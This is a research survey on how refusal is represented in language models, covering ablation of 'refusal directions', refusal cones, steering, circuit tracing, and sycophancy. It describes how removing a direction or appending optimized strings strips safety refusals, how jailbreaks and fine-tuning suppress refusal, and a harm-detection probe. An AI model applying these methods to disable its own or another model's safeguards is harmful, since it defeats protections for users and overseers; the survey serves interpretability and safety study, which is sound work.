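A one-paragraph prompt restored most of Llama-2's safe behavior. With the refusal direction removed in both conditions, the 70B model gave harmful answers about 14 times as often without the prompt as with it. The Qwen models changed far less, and two of the three gave more harmful answers with their prompt than without it.

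The wording of the prompts probably explains part of the contrast. Llama-2's default prompt includes fairly long instructions to be safe and to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's includes only the statement that it is a helpful assistant. Because both the model and the prompt differ between the families, the comparison does not by itself establish that Qwen would ignore a prompt like Llama-2's.

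The comparison within Llama-2 is cleaner, since only the prompt changes. There are at least three ways to account for it.

The most natural explanation is that Llama-2 was following instructions. A model that can obey a request to answer in French can presumably also obey a request to avoid illegal content, perhaps without relying on its trained habit of refusing. If so, the direction mediates refusals that the model produces without being told to, and refusals requested in the prompt can take a second route. The claim in the paper's title would then hold only for the first kind of refusal.

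It's also possible that there is a single mechanism with a threshold, and that the prompt strengthens its other inputs until they exceed the threshold without the ablated coordinate. This resembles the OR gate from the previous section. The direction would matter a great deal in one context and hardly at all in another, although the mechanism is the same in both.

Finally, a long safety prompt before the request may change which direction controls refusal. Ablating the old direction would then miss part of the new one. This explanation would be the least damaging to the idea that refusal depends on one direction at a time, but it would mean that the direction depends on the prompt as well as the model.

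Whichever account is correct, Llama-2 could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones after ablation and act on the difference, unless the prompt made it unhelpful about everything. Information about harm must therefore have reached the output by some route other than the ablated coordinates. The previous section called this a direct effect, and it appears to be large for Llama-2 with its default prompt. It is hard to say exactly how large, because HarmBench counts harmful answers, and an answer that isn't harmful may be a refusal, a watered-down reply or an incompetent attempt. Even without a system prompt, more than a third of the 70B model's answers were not harmful.

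The system prompt's effect should also inform how we interpret the near-total suppression of refusal in the first test. Companies that offer chat models to the public usually put their own instructions before the conversation, so a request without them is less realistic. For Llama-2, the claim that removing one direction disables refusal is most accurate when those instructions are absent. Other model families might show the same sensitivity when given strongly worded system prompts.

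### How far the causal claim goes

Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof. They show that a direction with these effects exists in each model they tried, but they don't claim to have found the best direction or the best way to look for one. They warn that the result may not generalize to untested models, particularly larger or proprietary ones. Outside researchers can't check the main models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic because those companies don't give them access to the activations.

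They also say they don't know what the direction means. The name "refusal direction" only describes the effect of adding or removing it. The direction might represent harm, danger, or something without a simple description. The experiment can't settle this, because different meanings predict the same results. If the direction represents harm, a model without it helps because it no longer detects that the request is harmful. If it represents the decision to refuse, the model may still detect the harm but help anyway. In both cases, removing the direction would stop the model from refusing, and adding it would make the model refuse questions about yoga. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark of safety across languages, describes later work that found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, so the distinction is real in at least some models.

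Of the four claims set out in the previous section, the study makes a strong case for sufficiency, and for necessity as long as no safety instructions precede the request. Specificity holds approximately, with TruthfulQA as the exception. The study doesn't establish uniqueness, because the researchers looked for one direction per model, and finding one doesn't rule out others that work as well. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports several distinct refusal directions.

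Full mediation is a stronger claim than any of these, and testing it would require patching both ways between matched requests. The addition test approximates patching one way, but the ablation test approximates neither.

"Mediated by a single direction" is accurate if it means that an experimenter can use a single direction in each model to strongly control whether it refuses. Leung similarly takes his own reproduction as evidence that one direction is enough to change the behavior, not that the model stores refusal along a single axis. The Llama-2 results count against the stronger reading that harmful requests cause refusal only through this direction, though the title suggests that reading.

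## Whether refusal has one direction or several

Arditi and colleagues looked for one refusal direction in each model and found one. The same model can have one refusal direction or many, depending on what qualifies, and later researchers have used different standards. Some count any direction that changes refusal when it is added and ablated. Others assign a separate direction to each kind of refused request, such as hate speech or a question with missing information. Others count the smallest number of directions that control refusal, and still others distinguish the decision to refuse from the judgment that a request is harmful.

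### Cones of refusal directions

The standard based on adding and ablating comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They require a refusal direction to have two properties:

- Monotonic scaling: the more of the direction one adds to the activations, the more likely the model is to refuse, and the more one subtracts, the less likely.
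- Surgical ablation: removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, and leaves its behavior on harmless requests alone.

These amount to sufficiency, necessity and a limited form of specificity, which a direction can have without mediating refusal.

A difference in means gives exactly one direction for each layer and token position. To look for others, Wollschläger and colleagues started with a random direction and repeatedly adjusted it to do better on both properties, with a penalty for changing the model's answers to harmless requests. They did this for Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models.

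The search helps explain why TruthfulQA scores fall, which Arditi and colleagues' benchmarks left open. The cause could be the loss of refusal itself, or the difference-in-means direction could mix refusal with something else. Across seven models, ablating the optimized directions suppressed refusal about as well as ablating the difference-in-means directions, but the drop in TruthfulQA scores was 40% smaller on average. In Gemma 2 9B, the score fell from 61.1 to 52.8 with the difference-in-means direction, but only to 56.7 with the optimized one. If losing refusal were the whole cause, ablating either direction should have lowered scores by about the same amount. So part of the drop comes from something other than refusal in the difference-in-means direction. The rest of the drop could have either cause.

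Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction has both properties. They call such a region a concept cone. Given N perpendicular directions b₁ to b_N, each of length one, the cone consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no coefficient is negative and at least one is positive. With N = 2, this is the quarter of a plane that lies between b₁ and b₂. Negative coefficients would spoil the cone, because adding −b₁ makes refusal less likely.

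To test a cone, the researchers drew 256 directions from it at random, ablated each one separately and measured how often the model then answered harmful requests. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested. As a cone's dimension grew, its weakest directions became less effective, and this happened faster in small Qwen models than in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped noticeably beyond four dimensions.

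Even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions, but a simple refusal rule can produce one. Suppose the model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ is at least 8, where x₁ and x₂ are an activation's coordinates along b₁ and b₂. Harmful requests have coordinates (6, 6), which sum to 12, and harmless ones have (1, 1), which sum to 2. Ablating b₁ leaves harmful requests with (0, 6), which sums to 6, so the model complies. Ablating b₂ has the same effect. Adding 6b₁ to a harmless request gives (7, 1), which sums to 8, so the model refuses. Directions between b₁ and b₂ work even better, and none of these ablations makes the model refuse a harmless request.

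Every direction in this quarter-plane therefore has both properties, yet the model uses only one number, the sum, which is a multiple of the coordinate along the diagonal between b₁ and b₂. One would expect a cone around a single control direction, because moving along any direction that points partly the same way also changes the coordinate along it. So finding a cone is not enough to show that refusal has more than one mechanism.

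One experiment suggests that directions in a cone have somewhat different effects. For each harmful request, Wollschläger and colleagues tried several directions from the four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective. They compared this with using a single direction and generating the same number of answers with some randomness in the choice of words. Varying the direction worked better with few tries, so the most effective direction seems to differ between requests. The advantage disappeared with many tries, because random variation in the answers mattered more.

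### Independent directions

Directions at right angles might seem independent of each other. If r·v = 0, ablating v leaves the coordinate along r unchanged:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x − (r·v)(v·x) = r·x

But this holds only at the edited layer. The next layer computes its output from the edited activation, so that output may contain less of r than it would without the edit.

Wollschläger and colleagues checked this in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction at right angles to the difference-in-means direction and ran the model on 128 harmful requests. At every layer, they recorded the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and each direction, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Ablating either direction reduced the activation's cosine similarity with the other in later layers, so the two directions were not separate causes of refusal even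 though they were at right angles.

The researchers therefore proposed a stricter condition. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent over a set of layers if, at every one of those layers,

cos(x, λ) = cos(x_μ, λ) and cos(x, μ) = cos(x_λ, μ)

Here x is the activation in an ordinary run, and x_μ is the activation at the same layer in a run with μ ablated from the start. Because each layer of the second run builds on already edited activations, the comparison includes indirect effects. Real directions satisfy the equations only approximately. The researchers searched for such directions by penalizing the squared differences, measured at the last token of harmful requests.

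This search found a refusal direction that was representationally independent of the difference-in-means direction, then further directions that were each independent of all the earlier ones. Each new direction tended to suppress refusal less well than the one before, though still much better than a random direction. The researchers suggest that this decline occurs either because the search gets harder as the independence conditions accumulate or because a model has only a limited number of such directions.

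The best evidence that these directions do different things comes from ablating several together. In Gemma 2 2B, each additional independent direction ablated reduced refusal further. Ablating four or more reduced it more than ablating the difference-in-means direction alone, though directions beyond the fourth added little. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no improvement, so the gain doesn't come merely from removing more dimensions.

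Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms mediate refusal. This is slightly stronger than their test supports, because directions that don't affect each other can still feed the same decision. In the example with x₁ + x₂, ablating b₁ leaves x₂ at 6. Apart from a small change in the activation's length, the two directions would count as independent even though both contribute to the same sum, as long as later layers didn't write that sum back along either of them.

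It's also possible that real inputs never change a model's activations along an optimized direction. To test this, the researchers searched for strings that, when appended to harmful requests, would lower the cosine similarity between the activations and the first independent direction. The strings they found lowered it substantially, so inputs can affect activations along this direction. With these strings, the model complied 36% of the time, about as often as when the researchers ablated the direction. But they had also selected the strings for making the model comply, so the drop in similarity may not have caused the compliance.

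The researchers acknowledge another limitation of the study. They trained all their directions to produce the same target answers, which they had generated by steering with the difference-in-means direction. This may have biased the search toward variations on one mechanism.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for reasons besides harm, such as being unable to do what the user asks or lacking essential information. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, a team at the Qatar Computing Research Institute studied 11 categories of prompts to see whether models use one direction for all of them. Six categories concern safety or content policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. Two concern the model's limits, such as requests to transcribe audio and questions that treat it as a person. Two cover incomplete requests and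 questions with no determinate answer. The last comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, or refusing harmless requests that look harmful.

In this study, a direction is the difference in means for one category, computed from 32 prompts of that kind and 32 harmless ones. The researchers computed these directions for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B, and compared Gemma's 11 directions with each other. Cosine similarities were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, with a high of 0.92 between hate speech and help with crimes, and a low of −0.06 between incomplete requests and over-refusal. Recomputing a category's direction from new samples gave average similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99, so these differences aren't sampling noise. The directions formed two clusters, one for safety and policy and one for the model's limits and unclear requests.

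A cosine similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Directions that far apart are clearly different, but they are much closer than chance would predict, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. This similarity could arise if each category's direction combined a component shared by all of them with one of its own, perpendicular to all the other components. If the shared component had weight a, the similarity between any two directions would be a², so a similarity of 0.5 gives a ≈ 0.71. Pushing by α along any of the 11 directions would then move the activation by 0.71α along the shared component, and all 11 would induce refusal if refusal depended on that component.

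The steering results fit this account quite well. The researchers used 100 prompts that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer, chosen so that the unmodified model refused 50% of each group. After a strong push along any of the 11 directions, Gemma refused at least 92% of the prompts it should refuse and 93% of those it should answer. The paper describes this shared effect as a single control knob.

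Results at full strength can't show much about how alike the directions are, though, because any push that makes a model refuse nearly everything will give the same numbers. With a weaker push in Gemma (α = 30), the refusal rate on prompts it should answer ranged from 38% for several of the non-safety directions to 82% for professional advice, so some categories need a harder push than others. Across categories, refusal of harmless requests rises along with refusal of harmful ones. The one clear exception is the direction for incomplete requests in Qwen, which left both refusal rates at about 50%, where they had started.

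The choice of direction had a clearer effect on the reasons the models gave. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model replied that it was a text-based AI without a body if steered along the direction for unsupported requests, and that stealing was wrong if steered along the direction for crimes. Gemma's refusals all cited its nature or inability when it was steered along the direction for unsupported requests or the direction for questions that treat the model as a person. The effect was weaker in the other models. Steering Llama and Qwen along the direction for questions that treat the model as a person mostly produced objections based on safety or ethics.

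Ablation showed more clearly that the categories differ. The researchers removed a single safety direction and tested the models on 47 prompts in each category, all of which the models should refuse. The table shows the percentage they still refused in six of the categories.

| Category | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with crimes | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 0% | 2% | 11% |
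| Treating the model as a person | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| No determinate answer | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 45% | 38% | 28% |
| Incomplete request | 34% | 11% | 15% |

The Gemma column is the easiest to interpret because the researchers chose prompts that the unmodified Gemma always refused. They reused those prompts for the other two models, which may not have refused all of them before modification. In Gemma, removing the safety direction eliminated nearly all refusals of requests about crime and hate speech, and more than half of the refusals unrelated to safety. Between a third and a half of the refusals in each non-safety category remained, so those must depend on something else.

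The researchers also ablated each category's own direction and tested the model on refused prompts from all the categories. Adding any of the 11 directions could make Gemma refuse almost everything, but ablating any one of them stopped no more than about 14% of its refusals, so these directions are sufficient for refusal but not necessary. Ablating a different direction, computed from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the WildGuardMix dataset, stopped 76%. But one of the 11 also came from WildGuardMix and stopped less than 2%, so the result seems to depend heavily on which prompts are sampled. In Qwen, two of the category directions stopped more than half of the refusals when ablated.

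To explain why such different directions have similar effects, the team used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large fixed list. Here the list had 16,384 features at each of three layers of Gemma. For each category, the team ranked features by how much more often they were active on refused prompts than on harmless ones and kept the top 1,000. At each layer, between 878 and 893 features were in the top 1,000 for all 11 categories. Adding the average direction of ten top features was enough to induce refusal in most categories.

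That looks like a large shared core, with a smaller set of features for particular kinds of refusal, such as requests to draw a picture or to write harassing messages. The size of the overlap should be treated with some caution. Only a small share of the features is active on any one prompt, so a list of 1,000 probably includes many that hardly matter. Ten of the lists also used the same harmless prompts for comparison, which makes them more alike. The labels are uncertain too, because GPT-4 assigned them from the prompts that activated each feature most strongly, and they could change with the set of prompts. GPT-4 linked one feature to messages meant to harm the public when it was given prompts from all the datasets, but to requests for unsupported media when it was given only prompts that models decline for reasons other than content.

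### The smallest number that gives control

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) ask how many directions are needed to control refusal, which is a different question from how many directions work. They treat k directions as a unit called a steering subspace. Addition can push the activation along any mix of these directions, and ablation removes the activation's components along all of them. The steering dimensionality of a behavior is the smallest k that gives reliable control.

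To make this measurable, they score each intervention by how often the model's answer shows the intended change and is also coherent. Call the scores S_add(k) and S_abl(k). A behavior has steering dimensionality t if neither score falls as k rises to t,

S_add(k + 1) ≥ S_add(k) and S_abl(k + 1) ≥ S_abl(k) for k < t

and if both stay roughly constant for larger k.

The team tested subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. For refusals of harmful requests, one direction was enough in both models. Adding it induced refusal almost as well as adding a larger subspace did, and ablating it suppressed refusal. Several ways of extracting the direction worked equally well in Qwen. In Llama, only principal component analysis failed, probably because it subtracts the average difference between harmful and harmless requests before looking for patterns, which removes the difference-in-means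 direction.

One direction was also enough when Wang and colleagues added a one-sentence instruction to decline harmful requests to the prompt. In Arditi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, Llama-2's default safety prompt restored most of the model's safe behavior. The two experiments used different models, and Llama-2's prompt was much longer. Still, the new result means that a safety instruction doesn't always enable a model to refuse without the refusal direction.

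When the prompt instructs a model to refuse everything, it declines even harmless requests, such as explaining the difference between nuclear fission and fusion. Ablating the safety direction did little to stop these refusals. The team then built new subspaces by having a model write both a refusal and a helpful answer to the same harmless question, and comparing the activations at the end of each. Even a five-dimensional subspace didn't reliably control refusal. In Llama, ablating it had little effect on refusal in any of the test settings, and in Qwen, ablating it made the answers less coherent.

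Wang and colleagues infer that refusal in general contexts has a much richer geometry than refusal for safety reasons. Their two findings are not equally well supported. Finding one direction that works is enough to show that the minimum is one, but if three methods of choosing five directions all fail, a better choice of five, or even of one, might still work. The new subspaces also came from activations at the end of finished replies, so the directions found there may reflect that the text was a refusal without being the ones that cause the model to refuse.

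The experiment shows that, at least in these two small models, the direction that controls safety refusals has little control over refusals the models were instructed to give. The two kinds of refusal can look almost the same to a user.

### Judging harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues' experiment did not show whether a model without its refusal direction still represents harmful requests as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for separate signals of harm and refusal at two token positions. Chat models receive each request in a template that adds a few special tokens after the user's last word. Zhao and colleagues found that models refused harmful requests much less often without these tokens, which suggested that the decision to refuse might form at their positions.

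Zhao and colleagues compared a model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt. At both positions, harmful requests that the model refused form one cluster and harmless requests that it answered form another. The informative cases are the harmful requests that it answered and the harmless ones that it refused. At the last instruction token, their activations tended to lie closer to the cluster that matched the request's actual harmfulness. At the last prompt token, they tended to lie closer to the cluster that matched the model's behavior. For example, a harmless request that the model wrongly refused tended to be near the harmless cluster at the first position and near the refused cluster a few tokens later.

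Zhao and colleagues define a harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations of harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token, and they take a refusal direction from the last prompt token. In Llama 2, they report a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two. Adding either direction makes models refuse harmless requests, so ordinary steering can't distinguish them.

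To separate the harmfulness direction from the refusal direction, the researchers followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No". Adding a direction should change the answer to "Certainly" if it makes the request seem harmful, but leave it at "No" if it only makes the model produce words of refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer, while adding the refusal direction generally did not.

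The test also works in reverse. The model normally answers "Certainly" when asked about making a bomb. Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed this to "No", as if the request had become harmless. Adding the refusal direction also produced "No". This second result is more revealing, because adding a direction that represented harm should have strengthened "Certainly".

The cake example shows that the two directions have different effects, but not that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. If that direction promotes the word "No", it could hide a change in the judgment. A reader of the researchers' online summary raised the related objection that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that "refusal direction" is a functional description, and that the direction may work at a shallow level by eliciting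 words of refusal, whose meaning depends on the context.

A later attempt to repeat the test had mixed results. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) added a harm direction to Qwen2.5-14B and reversed 33% of its answers. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 23%, but it fell to zero in a stricter test that gave every direction the same length and included a random one for comparison. In that test, the harm direction pushed answers slightly toward "safe". The causal evidence for a separate harmfulness direction is therefore stronger for Qwen2.5-14B than for Llama-3.1-8B.

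If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, an attack could remove one without the other. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, strongly reduced the refusal signal. The activation at the last instruction token, however, still resembled the activations for harmful requests. Similarly, after further training on examples that comply with harmful requests, the model stopped refusing, but its internal representation of harmfulness hardly changed.

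The researchers used this result to build a detector called Latent Guard, which checks whether the activation at the last instruction token is closer to the harmful or the harmless cluster. It does not use the model's response. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a later version of the classifier that Arditi and colleagues used. Latent Guard's accuracy was similar or better across several types of jailbreak. The largest reported gap was on prompts that use persuasion, where Latent Guard classified 75% correctly in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard. Latent Guard was also good at recognizing harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, and it kept working after the training that removed refusal.

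Latent Guard's accuracy, like that of any probe, isn't evidence that the model uses the representation when it decides whether to refuse. After further training, the harmfulness signal remained but no longer led to refusal, which suggests that the two can be only loosely connected. *HARC*, a training method from 2026, therefore tries to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions.

### How the findings fit together

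Refusal can have a five-dimensional cone and a steering dimensionality of one, because the cone's dimension describes how many directions work and steering dimensionality describes how many are needed. For example, the imaginary model that refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ reaches 8 has a two-dimensional cone, and any single direction in it gives full control. Wang and colleagues themselves found that several different directions could each control safety refusals.

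The simplest explanation for most of these results is that several signals contribute to a common tendency to refuse. Adding to any of them can push the model over its threshold for refusing, which would explain why so many directions induce refusal. Ablating one direction is a harder test because the other signals remain. For an ordinary harmful request, one direction contributes so much of the total that removing it is usually enough to prevent refusal. When the request is incomplete, or the prompt orders the model to refuse everything, the other signals contribute more and the model may still refuse.

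On this account, the harmfulness direction would be one of the signals that lead to refusal, and the refusal direction would lie closer to the output. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request while ablating the refusal direction would test this. If the harmfulness direction leads to refusal only through the refusal direction, the model should comply but still say, when asked, that the request could cause harm.

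Researchers disagree about how much the differences between directions matter. Ablating several directions suppresses refusal more than ablating one, which Wollschläger and colleagues take as a sign of distinct mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* treats the directions as mixtures of largely the same features, with the choice of direction affecting how a model refuses more than whether it does. The disagreement comes partly from the methods used. The argument for a single control rests mainly on adding directions, which would give similar results whether or not the mechanisms were separate. The argument for several mechanisms rests on ablation, but its main result comes from one model with 2 billion parameters.

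Findings on over-refusal conflict more sharply. If activations near the end of the prompt reflect whether the model will refuse, as Zhao and colleagues found, then wrongly refused harmless requests and refused harmful requests should differ from answered harmless requests in much the same way. The Qatar team compared these two differences in Gemma-2-9B just before the model's reply and found them nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) also found that activations vary along more dimensions during over-refusal than during refusal of harmful requests. Both results suggest that mistaken refusals aren't simply weaker versions of justified ones, although variation along many dimensions doesn't mean that control requires many. Zhao and colleagues worked with Llama and Qwen models, so the conflict may reflect a difference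 between model families.

Models also differ in how much their refusal depends on harm. Reblitz-Richardson patched activations between matched requests and measured how much of the resulting change in the refusal coordinate remained when the patch was limited to a single harm direction. About 33% of the change remained in OLMo-3-7B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. Widening the patch to include other moral content raised the figure to 85% in Llama but did not raise it in OLMo. However, OLMo rarely refused in these tests, so its result reflects a change in an internal coordinate more than a change in behavior.

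## How much of a behavior passes through its direction

A coordinate may let an experimenter control refusal even if it carries only part of the signal behind the model's ordinary refusals. In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) tried to measure how much of the signal such a coordinate carries for refusal and sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. Steering worked on both behaviors, but the coordinate seemed to account for far more of refusal than of sycophancy.

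### The circuits before and after a coordinate

The study traces computation through edges, each of which connects one component of the model to a later one. The residual stream is a running sum, so each component receives the total of what earlier components added, and an experimenter can change one term of that total for only one recipient. A circuit is a set of edges that together account for some effect.

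The reconstruction circuit consists of edges before the chosen layer that build the coordinate along the chosen direction. The transmission circuit consists of edges from that layer onward that carry a change in this coordinate to the output.

Finding either circuit requires a clean run of the model and a corrupted one. To find the reconstruction circuit for refusal, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used an ordinary run on a harmful request as the clean run and repeated it with the refusal direction ablated at every layer as the corrupted run. They then used EAP-IG to estimate each edge's contribution to the difference between the two runs. EAP-IG averages gradients at several points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean activations, which is much faster than testing hundreds of thousands of edges one at a time.

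Two formulas measure how good a circuit C is:

F(C) = [m(C only) − m(corrupt)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupt)]

N(C) = [m(clean) − m(C ablated)] / [m(clean) − m(corrupt)]

m is the quantity under study, such as the value of the coordinate. For m(C only), the circuit's edges carry their clean values and all other edges carry corrupted ones. For m(C ablated), the two are swapped. Faithfulness, F, measures whether the circuit is sufficient, and N measures whether it is necessary. Suppose the coordinate is 10 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. If it reaches 9 when only the circuit is clean, F is 90%. If it falls to 3 when only the circuit is corrupted, N is 70%. The researchers call a circuit faithful if F is at least 85%.

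For refusal, a connected circuit of 699 edges reached F = 98.84% and N = 93.90% on 64 new harmful requests. These edges are 0.27% of the 260,956 edges before layer 15, where the coordinate was measured.

The circuit has only 699 edges, but the choice of corrupted run limits what it explains. The edges bring the coordinate back up from zero, and some of them may do the same for a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, so they are not necessarily the edges that respond to harm.

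To find the transmission circuit, the researchers steered the model away from refusal at layer 15, at every token of the prompt and the answer. They compared this run with an unsteered one and found a connected circuit of 8,000 edges, about 4% of those available. The table shows how often the model refused 64 harmful requests when steering could act through different sets of edges.

| Edges that could carry the steering | Requests refused |
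|---|---|
| None (no steering) | 98.4% |
| All | 3.1% |
| Only the 8,000-edge circuit | 9.4% |
| Only a random circuit of the same size | 98.4% |
| All except the 8,000-edge circuit | 98.4% |
| All except the random circuit | 7.8% |

The circuit carries nearly all of the effect of steering, and steering does nothing without it. But this finding is only about how steering reaches the output, and an ordinary harmful request could cause refusal through other edges.

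### Restoring the refusal coordinate

Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu used a restoration test to connect the coordinate to the model's own computation. They damaged the computation before layer 15, restored only the coordinate, and measured how much of the lost refusal returned.

The experiment damaged the model by giving corrupted values to the 3,000 edges with the highest scores. This was a separate set from the 699-edge circuit, and its edges did not have to form unbroken paths from the input to the coordinate. The experiment then measured the log-odds of refusal at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

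| Condition | Mean log-odds of refusal |
|---|---|
| No damage | 4.943 |
| 3,000 edges ablated | −9.734 |
| Edges ablated, coordinate restored | 4.099 |
| Edges ablated, whole layer-15 state restored | 4.943 |

The damage lowered the log-odds of refusal by 14.677. Restoring the coordinate at every prompt token raised them by 13.833, which is 94.2% of the loss (95% confidence interval 90.7 to 97.6%). The odds of refusal fell from about 140 to 1 in favor to 17,000 to 1 against, then rose to 60 to 1 in favor. Ablating three random sets of edges of the same size barely changed the log-odds, which stayed between 4.55 and 4.70.

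The damaged edges can affect later layers only through the layer-15 state, so restoring that whole state undoes the damage completely. The missing 5.8% must therefore involve the part of the state at right angles to the refusal direction.

The calculation has the same form as the natural indirect effect divided by the total effect, except that the cause is damage to the model instead of a change from a harmless request to a harmful one. The 94.2% is therefore the share of this damage's effect that restoring the coordinate can undo. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu likewise describe the result as specific to this circuit and to a measurement at the end of the prompt, and they do not claim that all natural refusal is one-dimensional.

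The type of damage also makes a high figure more likely. The researchers chose the edges for their effect on this coordinate, and the corrupted values came from a run without the refusal direction. Such damage should mostly affect the coordinate, so restoring the coordinate should repair most of it. The drop in refusal is still informative. When the damaged model wrote full answers, it refused only 20.3% of harmful requests, down from 93.8%, even though the other edges before layer 15 kept their clean values and could have supported refusal by another route. Any such route was therefore usually too weak to produce a refusal by itself.

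Setting the coordinate to zero at layer 15 lowered the log-odds only to −4.064, while ablating the edges lowered them to −9.734. This gap is harder to explain, because the two figures should be about the same if the ablation only removed the coordinate. The ablation may have pushed the coordinate below zero, because edges that lower it remained intact. Or the ablation's other effects, which lower the log-odds by only 0.844 when the coordinate is in place, may matter more once it is gone.

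The researchers also tested whether layer 15 is a good place to divide the computation. They joined the 699-edge circuit to 10,000 later edges and compared it with an equally large circuit found by searching directly from input to output. The model refused 90.6% of harmful requests with only the joined circuit intact, 51.6% with only the direct circuit intact, and 98.4% when unmodified. A connected direct circuit needed about twice as many edges to reach similar faithfulness. However, the joined circuit passed on the whole layer-15 state, so the result is stronger evidence for dividing the model at that layer than for the importance of one coordinate.

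### Sycophancy has a control but a wider cause

The same study induced sycophancy with pairs of instructions, one asking for sycophantic answers and the other for non-sycophantic ones. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100. The researchers computed one direction from layer 15 activations at the end of the prompt and another from layer 20 activations averaged over the tokens of the answers.

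On 64 questions, steering along the layer-20 direction at every token lowered the mean score from 80.2 to 38.7. The score was 39.4 when steering could act only through a circuit of 2,998 edges, and 80.0 when it could act through everything except that circuit. By this measure, sycophancy can be controlled through a circuit as compact as the one for refusal.

Building the coordinate required a much larger part of the model. For the prompt coordinate, a connected circuit needed 16,451 edges, about 6% of those available, to pass the 85% threshold. The largest circuit tested for the response coordinate had 14,656 edges and reached only 77.1%.

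The most direct test comes from Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu. They gave the model stored sycophantic and normal answers to each question and measured the average log-probability per token of the sycophantic answer minus that of the normal one. This difference was 0.2508 under the sycophantic instruction and −0.1460 under the opposite instruction. They then ran the model with the sycophantic instruction but replaced parts of its layer-20 state, at every token of the answer, with values from the run with the opposite instruction.

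| Part replaced | Share of the difference removed |
|---|---|
| Response coordinate only | 29.73% |
| Everything except the coordinate | 48.51% |
| Whole state | 80.80% |

Replacing the coordinate lowered the preference from 0.2508 to about 0.133, which on average still favored the sycophantic answer. The direction causally affects the preference, but most of the difference between the two instructions does not depend on it.

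Even replacing the whole state removed only 80.80%, probably because the researchers replaced it only at the answer tokens, and later layers could still attend to the sycophantic instruction in the prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) points out that the residual stream provides a path around every mediator in a transformer. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu warn that these percentages come from separate interventions and are not parts of a whole, although the first two happen to add up to nearly the third.

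The 29.73% for sycophancy and the 94.2% for refusal measure different things, so they don't show that refusal is three times as one-dimensional as sycophancy. The sycophancy figure is a share of the effect of a natural change in the input, and corresponds to the total indirect effect, whereas the refusal figure is a share of the effect of artificial damage. The outcomes also differ, since sycophancy is measured as a preference between stored answers and refusal as the log-odds at the end of a prompt. A fair comparison would require exchanging the refusal coordinate between matched harmful and harmless requests.

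Other results in the study suggest that sycophancy depends on a broader mechanism. Ablating 50 edges that mattered for the difference between the two instructions lowered the mean sycophancy score from 80.2 to 45.9, while ablating a random set lowered it only to 72.0. But those 50 edges reproduced only 8.7% of the difference in the response coordinate. In another search, for circuits running all the way from the instruction to the answer, ablating 9,776 edges eliminated most of the sycophancy, but keeping only those edges gave a score of 27.4. Keeping sycophancy near its normal level took 99,979 edges, which gave a score of 75.1, compared with 80.5 for the whole model.

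*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) offers a possible explanation by comparing refusing a question with answering it correctly. A model can open any reply with a refusal, so one direction can control whether it refuses. A correct answer also requires a particular fact, which the direction cannot supply. Sycophancy may be closer to answering correctly, because to flatter a user about her business plan, the model has to work out what she hopes to hear and then write it.

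### A refusal feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Refusal can also affect answers that don't look like refusals. *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. When the researchers preceded each question with a statement suggesting that the user would do something harmful with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

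Since guessing would give about 50%, the model behaved more as if it had lost access to the right answer than as if it were consistently choosing the wrong one. But a feature that normally marks the correct answer was still more active on the correct option in 93% of cases, so the information was present and something stopped the model from using it.

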